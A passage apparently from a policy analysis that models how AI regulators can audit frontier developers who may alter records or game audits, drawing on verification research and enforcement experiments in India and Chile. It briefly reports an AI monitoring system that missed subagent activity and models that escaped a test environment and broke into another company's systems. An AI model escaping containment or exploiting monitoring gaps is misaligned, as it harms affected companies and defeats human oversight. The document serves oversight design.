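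Cover-up penalties can also be hard to enforce. After the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, the US Congress broadened the law on obstruction of justice in 2002, and the federal sentencing commission roughly doubled the sentence for serious obstruction in 2003. Prosecutors won convictions of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for destroying audit documents, and of the banker Frank Quattrone, for urging staff to "clean up those files". Sanchirico notes that higher courts found the jury instructions faulty in both cases. If a court upheld the added penalty of 8 only half the time, the AI developer's threshold would be about 44% instead of 36%.

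A developer might also avoid a penalty for altering records by never creating them. *(Non)Regulable Avoidance and the Perils of Punishment* considers offenders who have several ways to avoid punishment, some of which the law can't easily reach, such as not producing incriminating evidence. Deterring some kinds of avoidance doesn't necessarily reduce avoidance overall. An AI regulator could partly prevent developers from avoiding penalties this way by requiring them to keep specified records and treating a missing record as a violation. But it would have to decide in advance which records matter, and it could miss what happened in unrecorded meetings.

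Sanchirico thought that well-designed investigations often work better than penalties. He recommended methods that exploit the limits of human memory and reasoning, and the difficulty of keeping a group loyal to a false story. Many engineers take part in a frontier training run, so auditors could interview several of them separately and compare their accounts with the logs. Evidence from outside the company would make a false account even harder to maintain.

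### Making false records expensive

Altering records doesn't weaken deterrence if it costs enough, even if it often works. It raises the audit probability needed for compliance above 25% only if it costs less than the gain from an undetected violation multiplied by the share of audits it defeats. In the AI example, that limit is 60% of 4, or 2.4. If alteration cost more than 4, the developer wouldn't gain from it even if it defeated every audit.

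This suggests judging records by how much it would cost to fake them, as well as by whether somebody could. It fits an argument in *Evidence Tampering* (Sanchirico, 2004) that people should judge trials by their effect on everyday behaviour as well as by how well they uncover the past. *Evidence Arbitrage*, by Sanchirico and Triantis, goes further and describes contracts whose parties deliberately accept that somebody may later fabricate evidence, because the cost of fabricating it helps to create the right incentives.

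Tabbach (2010), in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argued that the law should sometimes encourage offenders to spend money on avoiding punishment, because the spending itself punishes them and may cost society less than prison. This argument is weak for AI audits, because fines cost society much less than prison does, and a developer that successfully alters its records can release a model whose risks nobody has tested.

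Advance warning lets a developer alter its records only when doing so is worth the trouble. Dechenaux and Samuel's *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* compares the two kinds of inspection when a firm can invest in avoiding detection. The best fine is the largest one possible when inspections are a surprise, but a smaller fine may be better when they are announced. The public draw that lets a regulator prove it is auditing could therefore give a developer time to alter its records if the auditor arrived several weeks later. The auditor should secure a copy of every developer's records before the draw.

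### Firms that change the practice after a sanction

A developer with accurate records can still defeat enforcement by changing its conduct slightly each time the regulator catches it. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) analyses a regulator that commits to a detection technology and a firm that decides whether to engage in a harmful practice. If the regulator detects and sanctions the practice, the firm can stop or pay to redesign it. The regulator then has to detect the redesigned version too.

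Because of the limit on sanctions, the model has three possible equilibria. In the first, the firm complies fully. In the second, it uses a harmful practice until the regulator recognises it, then stops. In the third, it redesigns the practice after every sanction and keeps causing harm.

As a much simpler example, suppose a harmful practice earns a firm 1 a month until the regulator recognises it, when the firm pays a sanction of 4. Redesigning the practice costs 2. The firm starts the practice if it expects more than 4 months of profit before recognition, and redesigns it if it expects more than 6.

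| Average time to recognise a version | What the firm does | Cases in the first year | Months of harm in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | Keeps redesigning | 1 | 12 |
| 8 months | Keeps redesigning | 1.5 | 12 |
| 6.5 months | Keeps redesigning | 1.8 | 12 |
| 5 months | Stops after the first sanction | 1 | 5 |
| 3 months | Complies | 0 | 0 |

A regulator that shortens the average recognition time from 12 months to 6.5 handles almost twice as many cases, but the firm causes harm all year either way. A further reduction to 5 months cuts the harm by more than half. Jin and colleagues likewise found in their full model that, below a threshold, investment in monitoring can add to the regulator's workload without reducing harm, while above it the firm stops redesigning. A regulator could easily abandon the investment too early or cite the growing number of cases as a success.

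The threshold becomes harder to meet if the firm can use AI to make redesign cheaper. If a redesign cost 0.5 instead of 2 in the simple example, the firm would keep redesigning until the recognition time fell below 4.5 months, so cutting that time from 6.5 months to 5 would have no effect.

An AI safety rule might penalise a particular shortcut in a required test. A developer could switch to a slightly different shortcut and give the auditor an honest log of everything it did, and the auditor might still not see that the new version breaks the rule. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a companion article about competition law, distinguishes in this way between detecting conduct and recognising it as harmful. It argues that enforcement depends on how quickly agencies learn new patterns, and finds similar behaviour in phishing, robocalls and investment scams. A rule that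 requires a result, such as a measured level of protection, should be harder to escape by redesign than one that lists forbidden shortcuts, but someone then has to measure the result reliably.

Automated monitoring is also limited if people have to review everything it flags. Jin and colleagues conclude that the false alarm rate then matters as much as the detection rate. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 log entries, 10 of which show a violation. It flags 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the other entries, about 58 entries in total. If staff have time to check 30 of these at random, they find fewer than 5 violations on average. Raising the detection rate to 99% would bring this to 5, while halving the false alarms would bring it to 8.

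### Schedules, sample sizes and escalation

How a regulator plans its audits can also make misreporting harder. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a company that reports a figure in each of 12 rounds. They based the timing on the six-month reporting cycle for very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. An auditor checks some reports against the true figure and flags any where the gap is too large to be sampling error.

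The simulations don't specify payoffs or solve for an equilibrium. Burnat and Davidson chose the company's reporting method in advance and measured how soon the auditor caught it under different audit policies, so the results don't show which method a company would prefer. The auditor also learns the true figure at every audit. The company can misreport when nobody is checking, or offer evidence too weak to prove anything, but it can't alter records to defeat an audit.

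Secrecy about the schedule made the largest difference. When the company knew which four of the 12 reports the auditor would check, it reported honestly in those rounds and exaggerated by 5 percentage points in the other eight. The auditor never caught it. When the auditor chose the four rounds at random and kept them secret, it caught the company in all 30 simulations. This was true both for a company that always exaggerated and for one that guessed the schedule and was honest in the rounds it guessed. On average, the auditor caught them by about the third report. The company that guessed also exaggerated less, because it reported honestly in some rounds that nobody checked.

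This supports keeping the choice of training runs secret until the developer has acted, and publishing the full list only afterwards.

Small samples also let the company escape detection. With 1,000 cases behind a reported figure of 50%, the auditor's margin for sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so the auditor can detect a 5-point exaggeration. With 100 cases the margin is almost 10 points, and the same exaggeration passes however often the auditor checks. Burnat and Davidson tested a rule that flags any audited report based on fewer than 500 cases. It caught the company at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest company that had few cases. An AI regulator could set a minimum number of trials for each safety test. This would cause less trouble for honest developers, because they can usually run more trials.

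Frequent audits also produce more false alarms, since each check has about a 5% chance of flagging an honest but noisy report. The auditor can correct for this by requiring a larger gap before flagging a report. In one simulation, where the size of the exaggeration varied, this delayed detection by an average of 1.5 rounds.

Under the last policy, escalation, the auditor checks every fourth round until it finds a gap of more than 4 points, then checks every later report. Against a company that always exaggerated, this halved misreporting in unaudited rounds compared with a check every third round. It also used eight audits instead of four, which accounts for much of the improvement. An honest company seldom triggers escalation, so a regulator with few auditors can keep most of them free until they are needed.

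Escalation failed completely when the company knew the dates of the first checks. It was honest on those dates, so the auditor never saw a reason to look further. A regulator could keep these dates secret too, or escalate in response to something other than an audit finding. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn to satisfy a rule on paper. One type of regulator in the simulation adjusts its threshold and audit rate when harm rises or when firms' figures cluster near the legal limit. A regulator of AI developers could watch for training runs that they report as just under a compute threshold. With only a handful of developers, though, two or three such runs in a year might be a coincidence, and the regulator would have to audit them to find out.

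## What an inspection of a training run can detect and what it costs

So far the audit cost function has been a formula that nobody has measured. In practice, a regulator would spend money on people who read logs, equipment in data centres and AI models that search through transcripts. This spending can raise I, the probability that an audit takes place, and d, the probability that an audit finds a violation when there is one.

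The developer cares about its chance of being caught, I × d, which is the chance of an audit multiplied by the chance that the audit finds a violation. In the AI example, this product has to exceed 25% before breaking the rule stops paying. If audits find half of the violations in the runs they inspect, the regulator has to audit more than half of all training runs. If they find fewer than a quarter, even auditing every run won't deter the developer.

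### How many records to check

Suppose an auditor reads a random sample of the records from a training run, and 5% of the records would reveal a violation to anybody who read them. Each record has a 95% chance of revealing nothing, so the chance of finding the violation in n records is

d = 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance of detection is 40% for 10 records, 92% for 50 and 99% for 100. The first record adds 5 percentage points, the fiftieth adds 0.4 and the hundredth adds 0.03. The square-root cost function in the AI example also has diminishing returns, but real costs may not follow either curve.

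A regulator can reach the 25% threshold by auditing many runs lightly or a few runs thoroughly. The last column of the table assumes that setting up an audit costs as much as reading 20 records.

| Share of runs audited (I) | Records read per audit | Chance that an audit finds the violation (d) | I × d | Average records read per run | Average cost per run, including set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
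| 100% | 6 | 26.5% | 26.5% | 6 | 26 |
| 50% | 14 | 51.2% | 25.6% | 7 | 17 |
| 40% | 20 | 64.2% | 25.7% | 8 | 16 |
| 30% | 35 | 83.4% | 25.0% | 10.5 | 16.5 |
| 26% | 64 | 96.2% | 25.0% | 16.6 | 21.8 |

If reading were the only cost, the regulator should audit every run and read six records each time. With the set-up cost included, it does better to audit 40% of runs and read 20 records in each. Set-up costs for frontier AI are likely to be substantial. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists background checks on the assessors, company-managed devices, supervised workspaces and escorts among the things a developer may have to arrange.

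Nobody knows what share of records a real violation would affect, but one accident provides a data point. Charnock and colleagues recount Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error in reinforcement learning had affected 8% of training episodes. In those episodes, the model's reward depended partly on what it wrote in its scratchpad, where it reasons before answering. An auditor who drew 50 episodes at random would have a 98% chance of drawing at least one affected episode, but would still have to recognise the error. If the auditor had only a 50% chance of recognising it in each affected episode, the chance of detecting it at least once would be 87%.

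An auditor needs a much larger sample to detect rarer violations. If one record in 1,000 reveals the violation, the auditor has to read about 3,000 records to have a 95% chance of finding it.

### When checking more stops helping

The formula assumes that each record the auditor reads has an independent chance of revealing the violation. Suppose a developer keeps its records in 20 weekly folders of equal size and skips its safety tests for one week. Again, 5% of the records reveal the violation, but they are all in one folder. An auditor who reads 50 records from a single folder chosen at random has a 5% chance of finding the violation, compared with 92% for 50 records drawn at random from all the folders.

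Missing records make a violation harder to detect. If half of the records that would reveal it are gone, an inspector who samples 50 records finds the violation about 73% of the time instead of 92%. If all of them are gone, the inspector can't find it with a sample of any size.

A data centre's electricity use can reveal that it is training a model. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the data centre's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in power meter readings. In simulations where the operator wasn't hiding the training runs, the method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

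At that false-alarm rate, a data centre doing nothing wrong would produce at least one positive result on 94% of days if the errors were independent, so an inspector couldn't rely on a single positive. Kimpson and colleagues instead accumulated evidence over time, which kept false alarms to about one in 1,000 per run. Against the most effective disguise, which nearly doubled the computing needed in a small training experiment, this test detected 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. But a run that is hard to recognise in one five-minute period tends to be hard to recognise in the next, because its rhythm changes little. For 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence did not build up on average, so the inspector would gain nothing by watching longer.

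### A game with a built-in chance of detection

The data-deletion game in *Governing AI Forgetting* accounts for both the odds of detection and the developer's incentives. The developer uses machine unlearning, which removes data's influence on a model without retraining it from scratch. An auditor can check whether the developer has deleted a file, but can only test statistically whether the model still shows traces of it.

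The model measures the remaining trace by a number ε, which is zero if the company has removed the data's influence completely. Leaving out false alarms, m independent tests find the trace with probability

1 − e^(−mε).

This is the sampling formula in another form. When ε is 0.05, one test finds the trace about 5% of the time and 50 tests find it 92% of the time. These probabilities are upper limits, because they assume the auditor uses the most powerful test possible. The paper also warns that tests on the same model may share errors, which would make extra tests less valuable.

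More thorough deletion makes the model less accurate, so the operator prefers to leave a larger trace. The auditor pays a fixed price per test. If any test finds a trace, the operator pays a fine and has to reduce ε to a required level. In the only equilibrium, the auditor always runs some tests and the operator never completely ignores deletion requests.

The paper's illustrative settings show how the price of a test affects the outcome. They include a required level of 0.1. With a fine of 20 and requests to delete 5% of the training data, its equilibrium equation gives:

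| Price per test | Average number of tests | Auditor's spending | Trace left in the model (ε) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 0.141 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 13.2 | 6.6 | 0.118 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 20.3 | 5.1 | 0.105 | 88% |

As tests get cheaper, the auditor runs more of them but spends less in total, and the operator deletes more thoroughly. In the AI example, by contrast, cheap audits reduced violations without raising the audit probability above 25%. The auditor needs more tests in the deletion case because more thorough deletion leaves a smaller trace, which is harder to find. Similarly, a developer that skips only a few safety tests would leave fewer records that reveal the violation than one that skips most of them.

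In the model, the auditor always gets a higher overall payoff if it commits to a number of tests and announces that number before the operator acts. However, an auditor that cares enough about fine revenue and savings will commit to fewer tests, and the operator will then delete less thoroughly. A regulator's payoff can therefore be a poor measure of compliance.

These results are a weak guide to the size of any effect. The experiments behind the settings used a model that recognises handwritten digits and has 7,850 parameters, far fewer than any frontier model. The penalty rule is also very strict, since at a price of 1 per test, an operator that exactly met the required level would still fail about half of its audits.

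### What the different kinds of evidence can show

A frontier training run leaves several kinds of evidence, which differ in how much they cost to collect and how far an auditor has to trust the developer. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors have to check both that the computing a developer declares was what it claimed and that the developer did no undeclared computing elsewhere. The paper describes six approaches. Three are technical: security features in chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies.

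Combining inspection methods is valuable when they fail for unrelated reasons. If three methods each detect a violation half of the time, independently of each other, at least one detects it 87.5% of the time. But if all three depend on the same log, the second and third may add nothing.

| Evidence | What it can show | Reliance on the developer's honesty | Main cost | Does it exist yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
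| Logs and documents | What the developer recorded, including safety tests | High | Time to prepare and read them | Yes |
| Cloud usage data | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Low, if the provider is independent | Low for basic usage figures | Yes, where the developer rents its chips |
| Chip records | Which computations ran | Low, if the chips are secure | Redesigning or replacing chips | Only some of the security features |
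| Network taps and power meters | Whether activity matches what the developer declared | Low, if inspectors secure the devices | Equipment and analysis | Mostly as research |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What staff did and why | Depends on staff, not only managers | Staff time and protection for informants | Yes |
| Assessors inside the company | How systems work in practice | Depends on the access they get | Skilled staff, security and computing | Two early trials |

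**Logs and documents** cover the widest range of rules and are often the only evidence of safety testing. They can be incomplete even when nobody is hiding anything. Outside assessors who studied the behaviour of OpenAI's AI agents in 2026 estimated that about 10% of the activity was missing from the transcripts, because programs had restarted or stopped early. A law that treated every missing record as a violation would therefore find honest companies in violation too.

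An accurate log can still give the wrong total for computing if the rules on what to count are loose. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that developers could leave out a lot of computing if the rules excluded repeated calculations and abandoned branches of a training run. Closing these gaps in the rules adds nothing to the cost of each audit.

If a developer has saved versions of the model from during training, an auditor can rerun a safety test on them and compare the scores, rather than rely on the developer's account of the test. Charnock and colleagues point out that giving assessors this access is fairly cheap and doesn't delay the release, and that the saved versions may show worrying behaviour that is no longer visible in the finished model. A matching score wouldn't prove that the developer ran the test at the time, but a very different one would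 need explaining.

Cloud usage data comes from the company that owns the chips, so the developer can't simply rewrite it. This data would be useful for enforcing a cap on compute. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* concludes that cloud providers could probably detect developers that split or modify their computing to avoid such rules. But usage figures don't show whether the developer tested its model. Encryption can also hide the content of the work from the provider, and *Compute Monitoring* treats access to that content as a separate legal question from access to usage figures.

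Governments may not collect even basic facts, such as who rents cloud computing. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), in a discussion of Chinese technology companies, described access to American cloud services as unregulated. A bill before Congress would let the government require cloud providers to check who their customers are. These checks would help a regulator find an undeclared training run, but they would help much less when a developer trains in its own data centres.

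**Chip records** were the basis of an influential 2023 proposal by the researcher Yonadav Shavit. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from a training run that followed the rules. Sampling would let inspectors monitor a very large number of chips by examining relatively few.

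Later work has kept the idea but looked for other places to collect the evidence. Baker and colleagues still regard chip records as the most informative option, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, including untrustworthy suppliers, and say that insecure chips may need replacing. Devices outside the chips could work with existing hardware. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps combined with random sampling from records that the operator has already committed to. The operator then could not choose its records after learning which ones the inspectors wanted.

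**Power meters** are simpler and reveal less. The method of Kimpson and colleagues detects a regular cycle in power use, so other software with a similar cycle can trigger it. It has been tested only on simulated data centres, and real ones may be less orderly. A meter could alert inspectors to an undeclared training run, and they could then ask for the records, but it would not show whether a developer had skipped a safety test.

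**Interviews and whistleblower programmes** need little new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes ready to implement but are unsure how effective they would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. If 20 people know and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, compared with 14% if only three know. The assumption of independence is again doubtful, because a threat from management could silence everybody at once.

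Interviews can also reveal practices that nobody wrote down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, obtained non-public information by sending a detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves when an assessor is present, or move sensitive discussions elsewhere.

In 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* gave an example of how to evade each of the ten methods it reviewed, so a regulator shouldn't expect any single source of evidence to be enough.

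### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessments combine several of these sources. Independent assessors, usually working in the developer's offices, get access similar to an employee's and can test systems, question staff and read documents. They can then check the documents against what they see in practice, which an auditor who receives only the documents can't do.

In the first trial, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The assessment found previously unknown weaknesses. For example, the monitoring missed all activity by subagents, which are agents started by other agents. METR described another weakness as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

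The second trial was an investigation at OpenAI in July and August, after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days on site but needed six. They examined roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, largely using AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI analysis alone cost about $400,000. The assessors couldn't query the model involved or get direct access to the relevant infrastructure data.

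Neither trial checked whether a developer had followed a legal rule during a training run, so their costs are only a rough guide to those of an audit. The trials do show that inspecting a small part of a company can take weeks, and that the work involved is hard to predict. A fixed deadline makes the budget predictable but may end the audit before the assessors have followed up what they found. Charnock and colleagues also consider continuous assessments and assessments that last until the assessors have met agreed criteria.

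In a continuous assessment, the assessors are always there, so there is little doubt that an audit will happen, and the regulator pays for what they examine rather than for a higher chance of audit. They don't have to repeat the set-up for every run, and they learn how the company works. Resident inspectors already work this way in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for instance, stations at least two at every plant.

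Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every three months. Anthropic's chief executive has promised ongoing access for an outside team, and OpenAI's has committed to employee-like access. The recommendation seems right for companies whose systems change every few weeks, but suitable assessors are scarce. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates very roughly that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or US might need hundreds of employees to audit advanced AI.

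Where continuous assessment isn't possible, unannounced visits would give assessors a better view of normal conditions than scheduled ones. Unannounced visits are hard to organise because a developer needs time to vet assessors and prepare secure devices. A regulator could do most of this in advance by keeping a pool of approved assessors and paying to keep them available, even in months when it didn't use them.

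### More audits or better evidence

Spending on salaries for extra assessors, site visits and computing for AI analysis mainly buys more audits. Other spending makes it harder for the developer to deceive auditors. It includes storage for records outside the company, sensors that the developer can't reach, secure computers for repeating part of a training run, and protection for whistleblowers. Embedded assessors can allow more audits and make deception harder if they have enough access to check the developer's account against other evidence.

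Better evidence saves money when audits simply miss violations, as it does when developers alter their records. If auditing a run with certainty costs 8 (c = 8), and the chance that an audit detects a violation (d) rises from 50% to 80%, a regulator that has committed to an audit policy can audit about 31% of runs instead of 50%. Its cost per run falls from 2 to 0.78.

The effect is even stronger for a regulator that can't commit but can hold unaudited models. As in the case of altered records, this regulator buys fewer audits when they are less reliable. Violations start to fall only when c drops below 8d²:

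| Chance that an audit finds a violation (d) | Price below which violations start to fall |
|---|---|
| 100% | 8 |
| 80% | 5.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 40% | 1.3 |

If audits find only half of all violations, the highest acceptable price for them is a quarter of what it would be for perfect audits. A regulator would therefore benefit from making audits half as reliable only if that made them much cheaper.

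Better evidence sometimes costs only a little more. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a meter taking one reading a second detected only 33% of undisguised training runs in five minutes, while one taking two readings a second detected nearly all of them. A regulator that had bought the slower meters would gain far more by replacing them with the faster ones than by installing more slow meters in additional data centres.

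Other improvements need research first. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures, suitable sensors and secure computing clusters among the technologies still to be developed or built. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that research and policy work now could make later verification cheaper and ease security concerns. Much of the cost of this work comes before the first audit, so a regulator that considers only the price of the next audit would never pay it.

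What a regulator should buy first depends on the rule. Independent usage data and power meters are promising for a cap on compute, because they can reveal computing that the developer left out of its log. If the rule requires safety tests, the regulator would probably do better to make developers save versions of the model during training and deposit the records of each test with a third party as soon as it is finished.

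## What happened when other regulators raised inspection rates

Regulators outside AI have paid for more inspections and better evidence, and economists have measured the results in randomised experiments. In most of these experiments, the agency agreed on an inspection rate with the researchers, so the results show how firms respond to a given rate but not how much inspection a regulator would choose to buy. The experiments most closely resemble a regulator that commits to auditing, although the agencies didn't always tell firms the rate.

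### Twice as many inspections, slightly better compliance

The most direct test took place in Gujarat, an industrial Indian state where the pollution regulator oversees about 20,000 plants. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) arranged for the regulator to double its inspections of randomly chosen plants. These plants became only slightly more compliant.

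The *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* reports that the sample had 960 plants, half of which got the extra inspections. In the year before the study, the regulator had inspected the average plant about 1.2 times. Shortly before the final survey, the researchers sent some plants a letter reminding them of the pollution limits. Among plants that got neither the letter nor the extra inspections, about 60% of pollution readings were within the limits. Extra inspections alone raised this by about 2.5 percentage points and the letter alone by about 3, but either difference could be due to chance. Another comparison showed an improvement that was statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level.

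This looks like the prediction for expensive audits, which replace holds without reducing violations. In Gujarat, officials don't seem to have gone easier on the plants with extra inspections, which could have had a similar result. The officials who decided on penalties didn't know which reports came from those plants, and Duflo and colleagues found no significant difference between how they treated those plants and the others. The small effect therefore needs another explanation.

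Duflo and colleagues attribute this result to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it concentrated on those it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while the worst suspects might get ten. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator targeted. An extra visit probably makes little difference to a plant that already expects ten, and it achieves nothing at a plant that was already clean.

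To estimate how much targeting matters, the researchers modeled a regulator that sees a rough signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce pollution most. In simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. The experiment supplied key numbers for the model but didn't directly compare chosen inspections with random ones, so the factor of three depends on the model's accuracy.

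Weak follow-up may also have contributed. At each step of a case, officials could warn the plant, punish it, inspect it again or leave it alone, and they left it alone 83% of the time. The regression results in the supplement imply that officials left plants alone about 70% of the time even when the last reading was more than five times the limit, though some of these plants may already have installed new equipment. Cases could also be slow. Inspectors visited one plant in September 2008, and the regulator ordered it to close in January. The plant installed equipment, the regulator ordered it to close again in May, and the case ended in June.

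The AI example assumes that the developer loses 12 whenever an audit finds a violation. If the regulator acted on only 30% of the violations it found, the deterrence threshold would rise from 25% to 83%. Raising the audit probability from 20% to 40% would then have no effect on a developer that feared only audits.

The targeting result also counts against choosing audits by public draw, whose appeal was that outsiders could check that the regulator keeps its promise. A random draw ignores whatever the regulator suspects. This was a serious drawback in Gujarat because there were so many plants and they differed so much. With five frontier developers, the regulator can look at all of them every year, so it mainly has to choose which training runs to audit and which records to read. It could use a public draw to guarantee a minimum audit rate and keep some auditors for runs that look suspicious,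 for example because a data centre's power use doesn't fit the developer's log. But those suspicions have to be well founded. Duflo and colleagues concluded that the Gujarat regulator targeted aggressively but had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

### Fish sellers who learned from inspections

Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake every September, when the fish reproduces. In 2015 the national fisheries agency let researchers decide how it would enforce the ban in street markets, and Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022), in *Slippery Fish*, tracked how the sellers responded.

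Fish sellers in Chile travel in groups, called circuits, which set up in different markets on different days of the week. The agency sent inspectors to 83 of the 106 circuits in the study. A seller caught with hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. Inspectors visited some circuits once a week and others twice, and they followed a fixed schedule for some circuits and an unpredictable one for others. To find out who was still selling hake, the researchers hired mystery shoppers, who posed as customers and tried to buy it. The shoppers didn't know which markets the agency was inspecting.

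Inspections reduced the share of stalls openly selling fresh hake by 18 percentage points compared with uninspected markets. When the researchers also counted hake that sellers had hidden or called frozen, the reduction was 13 points and no longer statistically significant. Some sellers kept the fish in a cooler behind the price board. Others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August, before the ban. The ban also covered frozen hake, but inspectors were lenient about frozen fish. Many sellers admitted to mystery shoppers that their "frozen" hake was fresh.

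More sellers used these tricks as they gained experience. By the end of the month, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in inspected areas were hiding it or calling it frozen, and after four visits almost all of them were. Mystery shoppers saw neither trick in markets more than 10 kilometres from any inspected one. An agency that judged its programme by the fish on display would have overestimated its success, and an AI regulator could similarly mistake altered records for compliance.

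The schedule made a clear difference:

| Type of enforcement | Change in stalls selling hake in any form, compared with no enforcement | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable visits | −6 points | No |
| Unpredictable visits | −19 points | Yes |
| Two visits a week | −7 points | No |
| One visit a week | −16 points | Only at the 10% level |

The gap between predictable and unpredictable visits is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036). Sellers facing a fixed schedule appear to have moved their sales to the markets and days that inspectors did not visit. The evidence for this shift is weaker, because the agency itself chose which market in a circuit to visit.

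Achim and Knoepfle argued for predictable inspections on the assumption that compliance lasts, but a seller who obeys the ban one day can break it the next. An AI regulator should expect the same problem with developers, who can run safety tests at one point and skip them later.

The result for frequency is more surprising and less certain. Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak report that more frequent visits backfired, but the difference of 9 points could easily be chance (p = 0.28). Their explanation is still worth following, because it adds learning to the choice between violating openly and altering the evidence. Suppose a seller gains v from selling hake, pays a fine F if caught, and expects an inspection with probability θ. Hiding the fish costs k and defeats an inspection with probability g. The seller then expects

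v − Fθ from selling openly, and

v − Fθ(1 − g) − k from selling hidden fish.

Each inspection leads the seller to expect more of them, which raises θ. It also shows the seller where inspectors look and where they don't, which raises g. Enforcement therefore works well at first and less well later, and frequent visits speed up both effects.

Suppose that in the AI example, altering the records still costs the developer 0.5 but at first never fools an auditor. From each audit, the developer learns how to defeat a further 5% of future audits. The regulator has committed to an audit probability above the 25% threshold, so the developer begins by complying.

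| Share of runs audited | Audits before violating pays again | Average number of training runs before that |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | 20 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 |
| 100% | 16 | 16 |

Auditing half of the runs deters the developer for longer than auditing 30%, but auditing all of them deters it for the shortest time. However, if the developer could never learn to defeat more than 70% of audits, auditing every run would deter it permanently, while the two lower rates would still fail. In Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's simulations, frequent inspection likewise fell behind for a while but did better in the long run.

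The hake ban lasts only a month, but an AI regulator would deal with the same companies for years, so long-run effects matter more for AI. The regulator should also expect developers to learn from one another. In uninspected markets within 10 kilometres of an inspected one, 4% of sellers hid their hake or called it frozen, presumably because they had heard about the inspectors. Frontier developers hire from each other and may use the same law firms. If the regulator changed its audit methods from time to time without telling developers how, some of what they had learned would become useless.

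The researchers also tested a campaign of letters, flyers and posters that asked consumers not to buy hake in September. It reduced sales in any form by about 13 points, as much as enforcement did on average, and didn't lead sellers to hide anything. The government later expanded the campaign. In the models, such a campaign lowers the gain from breaking the rule. If customers' reluctance to buy poorly tested AI models cut the developer's gain from 4 to 3, the deterrence threshold would fall from 25% to 20%. This would work only if customers could tell that a developer had broken the rule, or at least avoided AI models that nobody had audited.

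### Better evidence from the same number of audits

Another experiment in Gujarat changed the auditors' incentives without changing the number of audits. Since 1996, the state has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports the plant's emissions to the regulator. The plants chose and paid their own auditors.

*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials, reports that plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly. Many auditors probably skipped some of the tests as a result. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

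The audits revealed at most about 12% of these violations. The law already required an audit of every such plant every year, so adding more audits of the same kind would have been pointless. In the AI example, a detection chance of about 12% would be less than half of what is needed to deter a violation.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked at 233 plants and left another 240 under the old system. They assigned an auditor to each of the 233 plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

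Under the old system, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced these false readings by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. If false reports about particulates also fell by 80%, the audits would have revealed about 82% of particulate violations instead of 12%.

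The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, and the reduction came mainly from the dirtiest plants. The Gujarat regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closure, for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an honest audit. This fits the pattern in Young and Belmonte's games with several options, where the watched player first gives up whatever would hurt it most if the buyer found out.

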